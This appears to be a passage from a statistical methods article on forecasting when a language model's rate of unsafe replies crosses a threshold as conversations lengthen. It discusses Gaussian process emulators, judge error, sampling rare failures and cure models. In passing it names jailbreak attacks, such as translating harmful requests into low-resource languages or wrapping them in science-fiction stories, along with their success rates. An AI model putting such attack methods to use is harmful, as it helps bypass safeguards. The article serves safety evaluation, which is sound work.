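| Earlier text in the context | Varied from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, on a log scale, always the same type and in the same position |
| General examples in the safety training data | Varied from 10% to 60%, all from the same source |
| Simulated user | One separate model, fixed throughout |
| Requests and judge | Fixed throughout |

Using a separate model as the user matters because, if one model played both roles, as in Salmani and Lewis's tests, every change to the safety training would also change the attacker.

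The common suggestion of ten runs per input gives 30 runs. With 100 conversations of 51 replies in each, that is 153,000 replies, only a fifth more than Salmani and Lewis generated for a single long curve. Training costs more, because a Latin hypercube would use 30 different training mixes and so require 30 trained models. The tester could instead train six models and test each at five combinations of temperature and context length. This would give less information about the effect of training, and the five runs from each model would share that model's peculiarities, so the emulator's noise term should include a component for the trained model.

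This emulator could reasonably predict the curve for a 35% mix at temperature 0.8. It would say little about another company's model.

An ensemble of 30 released models from several companies, with release date, size and developer as the inputs, has the same number of runs and may be cheaper because the models already exist. But if neighbouring models behave as differently as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the fitted length scale for release date will be very short. The emulator will then predict roughly the average curve for any new model, with almost all of the original uncertainty. It would be worse if the models happened to improve steadily. The fitted length scale would then be long, and the GP would make a confident prediction about the next release, even though that release might come from a different population because the developer had changed its training methods.

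The developer's name could still be useful as a label. A GP can give each known model its own average level while pooling temperature data across all of them. This helps predict a known model's results at an untested temperature, but it doesn't help with a model outside the ensemble, which has no label.

### The price of a rougher kernel

If the curve parameters vary continuously but not very smoothly, the simplest remedy is a kernel that assumes less smoothness. *Gaussian Process Emulators for Computer Experiments with Inequality Constraints* (Maatouk and Bay, 2016) lists four common kernels in order of smoothness. The table applies them to the Manacá experiment's range of 10% to 60%, with an invented length scale of 20 percentage points.

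| Kernel | Functions it allows | Uncertainty midway between runs 10 points apart | Runs needed to keep it below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | Derivatives of every order | 4% | 5 |
| Matérn 5/2 | Two derivatives | 10% | 7 |
| Matérn 3/2 | One derivative | 18% | 9 |
| Exponential | Continuous, possibly jagged | 49% | 126 |

Uncertainty here is the standard deviation divided by its value before any runs. The figures assume no noise. They use only the nearest run on each side, so a full emulator with one of the three smoother kernels would do slightly better. A Matérn kernel needs a few more runs per input than the squared exponential, but they are worth it to guard against overconfidence. The exponential kernel would make emulating a trained model pointless, since the tester would have to train a model for almost every value of interest.

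### Splitting the inputs into regions

None of these kernels can represent a true jump. Kimpton, Challenor and Williamson (2019) explain in *Modelling Numerical Systems with Two Distinct Labelled Output Classes* that a GP fitted across a step overshoots near it and produces false ripples elsewhere. Crilly, Johnson and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The Double Emulator* that this happens because the GP has a single length scale. A long one suits pairs of runs on the same side of the step and a short one suits pairs on opposite sides, so the fitted value is a compromise that may suit neither.

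A treed GP divides the input space into rectangular regions and fits a separate GP in each. With three inputs and ten runs per input in each region, two regions need about 60 runs and four need about 120. Kimpton and colleagues point out that the cuts must be parallel to the input axes. If a model became unsafe only when temperature and context length were high together, the true boundary might be diagonal, and the treed GP would need many small rectangles to follow it.

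Deep GPs are more flexible because they pass the inputs through one GP before giving them to another, which can stretch the regions where the output changes fastest. Crilly and colleagues mention them as an alternative but don't compare them with their own method. A deep GP has more to estimate than an ordinary one, so it seems unlikely to do well with 30 noisy runs.

Another option is to predict the regime first. Kimpton and colleagues label each run as belonging to one of two regimes and fit a hidden GP that must be negative in one and positive in the other. The estimated boundary is where the GP crosses zero. In an example with one input and 12 runs, the boundary lay between 6 and 8. The method estimated it at 7.15, with an interval that covered roughly the whole gap. Their examples with two inputs used 20 runs for a straight boundary and 50 for a ring-shaped region. Each region then still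 needs its own emulator.

With one input and one large jump, locating the jump takes fewer runs if they are chosen one at a time. Each run at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so six runs would narrow a 50-point range to less than 1 point. This is harder with several inputs, because the jump then lies along a line or a surface.

### When the failure rate is zero in part of the input space

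Some combinations of settings may produce no failures. Engineers have a similar problem with simulators whose output, such as the amount of metal left after corrosion, reaches a minimum and stays there. If the output meets its minimum at a sharp corner, an ordinary GP does badly near it. In one of Crilly and colleagues' examples, the true output near the corner fell outside the GP's 95% interval.

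Their double emulator uses a classifier to estimate the probability $q(x)$ that the output is above its minimum $g$, and trains a GP only on the runs that are. If $M(x)$ is that GP's mean prediction, converted back from the log scale, the combined prediction is

$$\bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr)\,g + q(x)\,M(x).$$

In tests with 200 training runs on invented functions of three and eight inputs, the double emulator did best when the corner was sharp and the flat region was moderate in size. It performed poorly with eight inputs and a flat region covering 80% of the space, because few runs were left to train the GP. Crilly and colleagues used 300 to 500 runs on a simulator of uranium corrosion with eight inputs. There, the double emulator had better CRPS than the ordinary GP throughout, but its mean prediction sometimes had very large errors.

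Those are large ensembles by the standards of safety testing. The method also relies on knowing which runs are at the minimum, which is easy for a deterministic simulator. A model with a true failure rate of 2%, however, has a 13% chance of producing no failures in 100 replies, so some runs would get the wrong label. Modelling the failure counts as binomial would usually be better, because it avoids deciding whether a rate is exactly zero.

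### Curves that can only rise

Monotonicity constraints need no extra runs. Maatouk and Bay build the emulator from values at a grid of points joined by straight lines, so the whole function can't fall if each value is at least as high as the one before it. They sample only sets of values that satisfy this rule and match the runs. A smoother version applies the same idea to the function's gradient.

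In their example, they fit $\log(20x+1)$ from seven runs, with none between $x = 0.4$ and $x = 0.9$. The ordinary GP's interval is wide in that gap, and many of its sampled curves go up and down. A function that can't fall has to stay between the values at the two ends, 2.20 and 2.94, so the constraint narrows the interval.

A tester can safely impose monotonicity along the pressure axis for the cumulative probability of failure. It would be wrong for the per-turn rate in Jamil and Schmitt's data, where 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at turn 2 returned to a safe reply at turn 3. Across the inputs, monotonicity is a guess. Temperature, context length and the amount of safety data have each shown reversals in at least one experiment, and there the constraint would narrow the interval and move it away from the truth.

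## How few runs are enough?

Engineers usually start with ten runs for each input, so an emulator with three inputs gets 30. The slope team used 15 per input, or 75 runs for five inputs. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, trace the ten-run rule to work from the 1990s and try to explain why it works. They drew random functions from GPs, varied the number of runs, and tested how well an emulator predicted each run from the others. Their target was an average error below 10% of the output's range.

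The results depended mostly on how quickly the output changes with all the inputs together. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and has length scale $\ell_j$, they measure this by the total sensitivity

$$\tau = \sum_j \frac{1}{2\ell_j^2}.$$

The table applies their results to five equally important inputs. The last column follows from the rates at which their errors shrank.

| Total sensitivity | Length scale of each input | Are 50 runs enough? | Runs needed to halve the error |
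|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | Easily | 1.7 times as many |
| 10 | 0.50 | Just about | 3 times as many |
| 20 | 0.35 | Barely or not at all | 5 times as many |
| 40 | 0.25 | No | Thousands of times as many |

The rule is therefore partly a test of whether a few more runs would help. They will improve predictions that are already good with ten runs per input, but will hardly help if the predictions are poor. In that case, the analyst should probably simplify the problem.

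Loeppky and colleagues give an example of each. A model of how yeast cells respond to a chemical signal had four inputs, and 40 runs gave an average error of 2.8% of the range. Doubling the runs almost exactly halved that error. A model of Arctic sea ice had 13 inputs. For its most difficult output, going from 69 runs to 157 reduced the average error only from 9.9% to 9.6% and the largest error from 56% to 49%. The code had also crashed on 12 of the first 81 attempts, which suggests that it behaved erratically in some regions.

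Inputs that barely affect the output don't need their own ten runs. If an analyst has good reason to think that only three of eight inputs matter, 30 runs may be enough. But that is a strong assumption to make without checking. Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Computer Experiments*, point out that 200 runs of a simulator with 20 inputs are too few to fit a linear model with every pairwise interaction, which has 211 coefficients.

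They also show that a rougher function needs more runs. For four inputs and a Matérn 5/2 kernel with a length scale equal to each input's full range, it takes at least 112 runs to reduce the typical uncertainty to 5% of its original value. With the 40 runs that the rule recommends, the uncertainty can't fall below about 13%. Following the previous section's advice to use a Matérn kernel therefore requires more runs as the number of inputs grows.

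All of these figures are for simulators that give the same output every time. A language-model evaluation doesn't, so the figure of ten runs per input doesn't help decide how many conversations each run should contain.

### From noisy rates to noisy crossing times

As in the earlier example on the logit scale, the error in a crossing time is roughly the error in the curve's height divided by its slope. For a failure rate measured from $n$ independent conversations at each turn, the standard error of the crossing time is therefore roughly

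$$\text{SE}(t^*) \approx \frac{1}{|p'(t^*)|}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near a failure rate of 50%, 50 conversations give a standard error of 7 percentage points. If the rate is rising by one point per turn, the estimated crossing time has a standard error of 7 turns, and its 95% interval is about 28 turns wide. With 2,500 conversations, 50 times as many, the standard error falls to one turn.

Real curves can be shallower than this. In Salmani and Lewis's medical conversations with GPT-OSS-20B, the failure rate rose from 54% at the sixth reply to 72% at the 51st, or 0.4 percentage points per reply. If we used fifty independent conversations to estimate where the rate crosses a threshold in that range, the estimate would have a standard error of about 17 replies.

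Fitting a smooth curve improves on these figures because it uses measurements from other turns. The improvement is smaller when the tester follows the same conversations throughout, because the errors at neighbouring turns are then correlated.

The formula also breaks down when failures are rare. If none of 50 conversations fails, the estimated standard error is zero, but nobody should conclude that the model is perfectly safe. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, describe the standard exact alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval. After $n$ safe responses, the 95% interval runs from zero to

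$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

If no failures occur, the upper limit of the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 7.1% for 50 responses and 0.15% for 2,500. A tester who sees no failures in 50 responses therefore can't rule out a rate of 5%.

### When conversations count for less

The 2,500 conversations in that calculation are independent. Salmani and Lewis also had 2,500 for each long curve, but those came from 50 random seeds, an average of 50 per seed. If conversations that share a seed tend to turn out alike, the later ones from each seed add less information. With $m$ conversations per seed and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the effective number is

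$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation $\rho$ is 0, all 2,500 count. If it is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 420 independent ones, and the standard error at a 50% failure rate rises from 1 percentage point to 2.4. If it is 1, they are equivalent to 50. A tester can estimate $\rho$ by comparing how much failure rates vary between seeds with how much they would vary by chance.

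Requests cause the same problem, and probably a larger one. Suppose a tester runs 50 conversations on each of 50 requests, and the model always complies with half of the requests and always refuses the rest. After the first conversation on each request, the other 49 add nothing. This doesn't matter if the tester only wants the failure rate on those 50 requests, but for estimating the rate on other requests, the 2,500 conversations amount to a sample of 50.

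*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that generating 100 answers to each request is one experiment, and it can't show how much the result would change if someone reran the whole procedure, including the search for attack prompts. An emulator needs some full reruns because its noise term should cover everything that varies between two runs at the same settings.

### Repeat a setting or try a new one?

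A tester with one run left can repeat an earlier setting, which reduces the noise there, or try a new one, which fills a gap. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Replication or exploration?*, choose whichever leaves the lower average predictive variance across the input space.

In a small example of this choice, the tester has three equally spaced temperatures and has already run the middle one. The true logits have a prior variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours and 0.41 between the two ends. The table gives the average variance that remains after a second run of the same size, when failure rates are near 50% and the noise is treated as normal.

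| Conversations per run | Repeat the middle temperature | Try one of the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With 40 conversations per run, the first result is already fairly precise, so testing a new temperature is clearly better than repeating the middle one. With one conversation per run, repeating the middle temperature is marginally better, because it provides information about both ends. A tester whose runs each contain dozens of conversations should therefore usually spread further runs over new settings.

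Repeating runs at the same setting also saves computation. A GP makes the same predictions from the average at each setting as from the individual observations, provided the noise variance at each setting is divided by the number of repeats. For 30 settings with 100 conversations each, averaging shrinks the covariance matrix from 3,000 rows to 30, and inverting it takes about a million times less computation.

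Binois and colleagues also let the noise variance change across the inputs. Their GP estimates where the simulator is noisiest, and they repeat more runs there. They warn that very noisy simulators can need thousands of observations even with few inputs.

For failure rates, the binomial formula already gives the tester much of the pattern of noise across settings. A standard error of 0.3 on the logit scale requires 44 conversations when the failure rate is 50%, 234 when it is 5% and 1,122 when it is 1%. If every setting in an ensemble gets 100 conversations, the estimates for the safest settings will therefore be the least precise on this scale. But the formula leaves out differences between trained models, which only repeated training can measure.

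Sung, Hung and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Gaussian Process Model for Computer Experiments with Binary Time Series*, avoid normal noise altogether. They studied simulations in which a red blood cell repeatedly touches another cell and either sticks or doesn't. Cells that have just stuck seem to behave differently at the next contact, so the trials aren't independent. With one step of memory, their model is

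$$\operatorname{logit} p_t(x) = \alpha_0 + \alpha^{\top}x + \varphi\, y_{t-1} + \gamma^{\top}x\, y_{t-1} + Z_t(x),$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is 1 if the previous trial succeeded and $Z_t$ is a GP over the inputs. The term with $\gamma$ lets the inputs change the strength of the memory.

This would suit conversations, where one unsafe reply makes another more likely. For example, with a baseline logit of −2 and $\varphi = 3$, the chance of an unsafe reply is 12% after a safe one and 73% after an unsafe one. The model can estimate the hazard and the per-turn rate together, but it needs the label of every reply in order, not just a failure rate for each turn.

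### Errors that more conversations don't remove

A judge can label a safe reply unsafe, or miss an unsafe one. If its sensitivity (the share of unsafe replies it catches) is $s$ and its false-positive rate is $f$, the rate it reports is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - f}{s - f}.$$

If the judge has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, an observed failure rate of 10% means a true rate of 5.9%. If the true rate is rising by one percentage point per turn, a tester who ignores the judge's errors will report the 10% crossing about four turns early. The distortion is smaller in the middle of the range, where an observed rate of 50% means a true rate of 53%.

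The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $s$ and $f$. Suppose the tester found the 5% false-positive rate by having people check 200 safe replies. That estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which by itself gives the corrected rate of 5.9% a 95% interval of about 2.5% to 9.2%. Running 2,500 conversations instead of 50 would not narrow that interval, so the tester would do better to collect more human labels.

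Repeated attempts make the problem much worse, because one false positive is enough to count a request as broken. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge mislabels only 0.1% of its replies, independently each time. After 1,000 attempts the measured ASR@N is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

A judge that seems excellent on single replies can produce an entire failure curve from its errors alone, including a crossing of the 50% threshold at attempt 693. Errors that always occur on the same kinds of reply would accumulate differently, so testers should check the judge on the complete procedure.

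The October 2026 comparison in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how far judges can disagree. It tested eight attacks on three small models, using 50 harmful requests. Keyword matching counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Under this method, an attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first, succeeding 96.0% of the time. Under a model judge that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, the same attack ranked last, at 2.7%.

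Many of the translation attack's apparent successes were only translations. In 31 of 50 replies, the model Vicuna put the request back into English without answering it. Keyword matching is clearly wrong about those replies, but the model judge may be wrong about others, since nobody had validated it for this task. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%. It gave an attack based on science-fiction stories 0%, while the model judge gave that attack 37.3%.

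An emulator can't separate a change in the model from a change in the judge's errors. If higher temperatures produce more incoherent replies and the judge mislabels some of them as unsafe, the emulator will predict a higher failure rate at those temperatures. A small set of human labels would reveal this, but only if it covers several temperatures.

### Borrowing results from other models

So far, the emulator has started from scratch with each model. Developers have often tested many similar models on the same questions, and those results can supply a prior. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this idea in an evaluation system from Google DeepMind. They report that it needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a model's failure rate to within 1 percentage point.

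Their GP takes prompts as inputs instead of settings. Its mean for each benchmark question is the share of earlier models that failed it, and its covariances record which questions those models tended to fail together. A new model's answer to one question therefore changes the predictions for related questions. The estimated failure rate is the average prediction over the benchmark, including questions the new model hasn't been tested on. This is Bayesian quadrature, which treats an unknown average as a random quantity and calculates its uncertainty from the GP.

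At each step, ProEval picks the question that will most reduce the variance of that average. A GP's variance doesn't depend on the answers, so the tester can choose a whole batch in advance and send the questions in parallel.

Suppose earlier, similar models have an average failure rate of 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between models, and that failure on one particular question has a correlation of 0.6 with a model's overall failure rate. If a new model fails that question, its estimated failure rate rises to about 39%. If it passes, the estimate falls to about 26%. In both cases the standard deviation drops from 10 points to 8. A tester who ignored the earlier models would need about 33 random questions to reach the same precision. Data from the earlier models alone gives as much precision as 21 random questions, so it accounts for most of the saving.

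With a budget of 1% of each benchmark, the version of ProEval that used other models' scores estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on nine benchmarks with errors of 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points. Random sampling had average errors of 4.0 to 10.8 points. When no scores from other models were available for a benchmark, ProEval's GP relied on similarities in the wording of the questions and beat random sampling on six of the nine.

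The figure of 8 to 65 samples covers one model on four benchmarks. It is the smallest number of samples at which the error was within 1 point, and a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when the error is that small. In the safety benchmarks, models judged whether content was harmful, and their verdicts were compared with human labels. None of these benchmarks measured how often a model complies with a harmful request, let alone under sustained pressure.

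A badly chosen prior can be worse than none. In one test, including unsuitable earlier models raised the error by as much as 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks, uses only those in the new model's group, and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three models. The rule is sensible, but it removes the advantage of using a prior when a developer changes its training methods and most needs a quick answer. Franco's two Fable models show that even consecutive releases may not belong in the same group.

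ProEval estimates a failure rate at one point, not a curve. A tester could run it separately at turns 5, 10, 20 and 40, or add the turn number as an input to the GP, but either way the prior would need earlier models' results at those turns, and few exist. ProEval also saves work by using similarities between requests, so it doesn't help a tester who wants the failure curve for a single request.

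Huang and colleagues assumed normally distributed noise even though every score was 0 or 1, because this keeps the formulas exact. They also tried a GP classifier, which handles binary data properly, but it often did worse. They call for more work before drawing conclusions, but the result suggests that the theoretically correct noise model won't always give the better forecast when data are scarce.

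### Putting runs near the threshold

A Latin hypercube spreads runs evenly, including over settings where the failure rate is obviously far below the limit. If only the crossing matters, the tester can choose runs one at a time and concentrate on settings that might fall on either side. For a threshold $c$ and an emulator with mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$, the probability that setting $x$ is above the threshold is

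$$\pi(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(x) - c}{s(x)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Suppose the threshold is 50% at turn 20. The emulator predicts 15% for one setting, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and 45% for another, with a standard deviation of 15. A general-purpose design would test the first, where the uncertainty is slightly greater. But that setting has only a 1% chance of being above the threshold, compared with 37% for the second, so a threshold-seeking design would test the second.

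*Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (Lyu, Binois and Ludkovski, 2018) adapts such designs to very noisy simulators with one to six inputs. Some of its GPs allow for occasional extreme errors, and another models only whether the output is above or below the threshold. Noise creates a difficulty that deterministic simulators don't have. If the true rate at some setting is 48%, 2 points from the threshold, it takes about 2,500 conversations to reduce the standard error to 1 point. A design that always samples the setting that is hardest to classify as above or below the threshold could use most of its budget on a difference too small to matter.

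Engineers use similar methods to estimate the overall probability that a structure fails. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) aims to do this with hundreds of runs, where earlier methods could take thousands. Those methods train an emulator first and then need separate runs to estimate the probability, whereas this one uses the same runs for both. It favours inputs that the GP predicts will fail, weights each result to correct for this, and always samples some inputs from elsewhere in case the GP has missed a failure region.

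The balance between exploring and concentrating matters a great deal. Speers and colleagues compared an adaptive GP with importance sampling on two models of offshore structures. The GP needed fewer computationally intensive runs when they already knew how much weight to put on exploration, but importance sampling was more reliable when they didn't. A safety tester with a new kind of attack wouldn't know the right weight.

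Choosing prompts in this way also makes the raw failure count misleading. When ProEval searched a fixed set of general reasoning questions for likely failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the questions ProEval picked, compared with 17% of a random selection. The method is good at finding failures, but reporting 48% as the model's failure rate would greatly overstate it.

Threshold-seeking designs also save less work in language-model testing than in slope engineering, where an engineer can pick any combination of height and angle. A tester who wants the failure rate at turn 40 has to generate the first 39 turns too. The designs therefore help testers choose inputs such as temperature or the amount of safety training, but not points along a conversation. They also target a single threshold, so the tester loses the main advantage of emulating a whole curve.

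### Failures too rare to see

At the start of a curve, the failure rate may be so low that ordinary sampling finds no failures. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 500 attempts have a 95% chance of producing none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples. Its estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

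They take the samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activations. They then correct for the change. If $q(x)$ is the unsafe version's probability of producing response $x$, and $p(x)$ is the original model's, the estimate from $k$ responses is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000.

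The same paper shows why rare failures matter. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 plain harmful requests when the researchers took its single most likely response, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when they drew 10,000 random samples per request. Judge errors could account for part of this increase, since a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests over that many samples. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent changes in wording could alter a request's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of what users will encounter.

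Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer instead of estimating it. A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible answers form a tree, and each answer's probability is the product of the probabilities along its branch. They search the branches most likely to be harmful and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. As long as the judge is right, this total can't exceed the true probability, however poor the search was, but it could be far below it.

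Both methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside tester can't use them on most commercial models. They are also designed for single responses. In a long conversation, the correction weights multiply from turn to turn, so a few conversations could dominate the estimate. These methods would be most useful for measuring the low, early part of a curve. Near a 50% threshold, failures are common enough that ordinary sampling works well.

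### When it is easier to run the test

An emulator is worthwhile only if the simulator is expensive, and language models are quickly getting cheaper. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

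At the lower price, the 153,000 replies in the previous section's 30-run design would cost about $60. Long conversations would cost more, because the model has to process the earlier messages before each reply. Still, a tester who can afford 30 such curves can probably afford to measure the one at the setting that matters, which avoids every assumption about kernels and neighbouring runs. Even a fixed budget would buy 13 times as many conversations a year later, reducing the sampling error by a factor of 3.6. The 7-turn error from 50 conversations would fall to about 2 turns.

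This is a strong argument against emulating a cheap model at a few settings, but it has exceptions. Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of performance, while safety testers usually want to test the newest models, which can cost more than their predecessors, as GPT-5 did in the monitoring study. Human labor also doesn't get 13 times cheaper each year, so tests that need human attackers or human labels will stay expensive.

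An emulator is most clearly useful when each run requires training a model, because a laboratory may be able to afford only 30 trained models, even if querying each one costs almost nothing. Emulation also makes sense when someone needs failure rates for thousands of combinations of settings, for instance to find which ones keep the rate below a limit.

Cheaper replies don't help when the pressure axis is calendar time, because any statement about next month's version of a model is a forecast from earlier points.

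## Can a crossing be forecast before any run has reached it?

A crossing is easiest to forecast at a new setting inside the tested range. If the runs at temperatures 0.6 and 0.8 both crossed 50%, an emulator can interpolate the crossing time at 0.7, provided the curves change smoothly with temperature. Extending a partial curve is harder, for instance when a tester has 10 turns of data on a new model and 50 turns on several older ones. A crossing is hardest to forecast when no run in the ensemble has reached the threshold. The emulator then has no example of how a curve gets there, so the forecast has to rely on assumptions.

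### Finishing a curve that has begun

In one of their simulations of a motor fault, Widjiantoro and colleagues let the damage grow slightly faster than a straight line. They stopped the data at 6.5 seconds and used four methods to forecast when the damage would reach a critical level. The damage reached it 2.89 seconds later, but the forecasts ranged from 3.06 to 3.25 seconds, so all four were late, by 6% to 13%. Each method extrapolated the recent growth rate and missed the acceleration. They also simulated a fault that suddenly got worse, and point out that nobody could infer such a jump from the data before it.

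Older curves can help with acceleration, if they accelerated too. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, estimate a GP's mean and covariance from past curves instead of choosing a standard kernel. With $S$ complete past curves $f_i$, whose average is $m$, the covariance is

$$k(t,t') = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\bigl(f_i(t)-m(t)\bigr)\bigl(f_i(t')-m(t')\bigr).$$

The covariance between failure rates at turns 10 and 50 is large if the models that failed unusually often at turn 10 also did so at turn 50. A standard kernel would put it near zero because the two turns are far apart.

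They tested the method on learning curves, which track a neural network's performance over 50 passes through its training data. They cut the curves short and forecast the rest. Their GP beat a power law, a neural network trained to extrapolate such curves, and the forecast that performance would not change. Its advantage was greatest when they had observed only a small part of the curve.

This result is encouraging, but it drew on up to 1,000 past curves for each of 35 datasets, and 60% of those curves were complete. A safety tester may have 30 curves from a handful of models. Beyond the end of the longest past curve, the method goes back to a standard kernel, so it doesn't help with a threshold that no run has reached.

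### Past the last observation

A standard GP placed directly on the pressure axis forecasts poorly beyond the tested range. Suppose a model's failure rate is 40% at turn 30, the last turn tested. The GP models the logit of the failure rate, using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 10 turns. Its prior mean is a logit of −2 (a 12% failure rate), and its prior standard deviation is 1.5 logits. The table shows its forecasts from the turn-30 rate alone, treated as exact.

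| Turns past the data | Correlation with turn 30 | Prior variance remaining | Forecast failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 22% | 36% | 12% to 69% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 63% | 26% | 3% to 79% |
| 20 | 0.135 | 98% | 14% | 1% to 76% |
| 30 | 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 12% | 1% to 72% |

The forecast falls from 40% to 14% in 20 turns because the GP is returning to its prior mean, not because anything in the data suggests that the model is about to become safer. The wide interval reflects the uncertainty better than the central forecast does, but a tester could have written it down before running anything.

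Earlier turns add some information because they show which way the curve was heading. If the tester knew the exact slope at turn 30 as well as the rate, 91% of the prior variance would remain 20 turns later. Knowing the exact curvature too would reduce this to 76%. Noisy failure rates give much rougher estimates of the slope and curvature.

(Software differs in what it calls a length scale. The kernel in the MUCM toolkit leaves out the factor of 2 in the exponent, so a length scale of 10 there gives a correlation of 0.018 at 20 turns.)

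### Three curves through the same data

The usual remedy is to give the GP a trend. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (Iooss and Le Gratiet, 2017) models a simulator's output as a straight line in the variable of interest plus a GP for the departures from that line. Far from the data, the GP part fades and the forecast follows the line. This gives a crossing date, but the date depends on the assumption that the trend is straight.

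Suppose a tester measures failure rates of 20% at turn 10 and 30% at turn 30. All three curves below pass through both points.

| Assumed curve | Rate at turn 20 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Logit rises in a straight line with the number of turns | 24.7% | About turn 61 |
| Logit rises in a straight line with the logarithm of turns | 26.0% | About turn 169 |
| Rate rises quickly, then levels off exponentially | 27.3% | Never (levels off at 32%) |

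Measuring the failure rate at turn 20 with 500 conversations gives a standard error of 2 percentage points, which is too large to tell the three curves apart. They differ more at turn 1, where their failure rates are 16%, 7% and 3%. But in the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis ran, the curve bent after the first few turns, so the curve that fits best at the start may still be wrong later.

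An interval calculated within one family doesn't account for this problem. In an example from *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), the uncertainty band around a power-law forecast widens with distance from the data, but the band is conditional on the power law and a fixed floor. The slope emulator's forecast for run 1 had the same limitation, as do the rival laws of repeated attempts. Climate scientists face the same problem when they try to predict when ice sheets or ocean currents will collapse. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) concludes that historical data can't support robust dates, partly because any extrapolation depends on modelling assumptions.

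A tester can at least average over the families. If family $j$ has weight $w_j$, the probability that the crossing has happened by turn $t$ is

$$\Pr(t^* \le t) = \sum_j w_j \Pr\nolimits_j(t^* \le t).$$

In this example, the three curves have equal weight. The crossing time is log-normal for the first two, with a median of turn 61 for the first and turn 169 for the second, and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6 on the log scale. The probability of a crossing is then 5% by turn 44, 38% by turn 100 and 65% by turn 500. It never exceeds 67%, because the third curve levels off below the threshold.

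Data can shift the weights towards families that fit better. When several fit about equally well, as here, the weights stay close to the tester's starting values, and the tester should publish them. The priors within each family also matter. *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), which builds each curve as a weighted sum of three standard shapes, points out that an earlier method's flat prior put almost all its probability on impossible curves, such as those that leave the range from 0 to 1. Plotting a few hundred curves drawn from the prior would reveal this problem.

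### Conversations that never fail

For the cumulative failure rate, survival analysts have a standard way to allow for cases that never fail. It is called a mixture cure model, because medical statisticians use it for patients whose disease never returns. With a share $q$ of conversations that will never fail, the share still safe after turn $t$ is

$$S(t) = q + (1-q)\,S_u(t),$$

where $S_u$ is the survival curve of the rest. The failure rate levels off at $1-q$, so it never reaches a threshold above that. The share of unbreakable requests in Feng and colleagues' extension plays the same role.

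The difficulty is estimating $q$. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that the study has to last until nearly everyone who can fail has failed. Before that, a cured patient looks the same as one who will relapse later.

Here is an invented example for a language model:

| Assumption | Failed by turn 5 | Failed by turn 10 | Reaches 50% |
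|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation can fail, with a 2% hazard per turn | 9.6% | 18.3% | Turn 35 |
| 60% never fail, and the rest have a 5.3% hazard | 9.5% | 16.8% | Never |

Even with 1,000 conversations, the standard error at turn 10 is 1.2 points, so a ten-turn test can barely distinguish a failure rate that crosses the threshold at turn 35 from one that never crosses it.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a check for whether the data go far enough to support a cure model. A cure model passes only if it fits better than one without a cured share, the cured share is above 2.5%, and the ratio of the fitted $S_u$ to the fitted $S$ at the end of the study is below 5%. If the second row of the table is true, this ratio is 70% at turn 10 and would take about 65 turns to fall below 5%.

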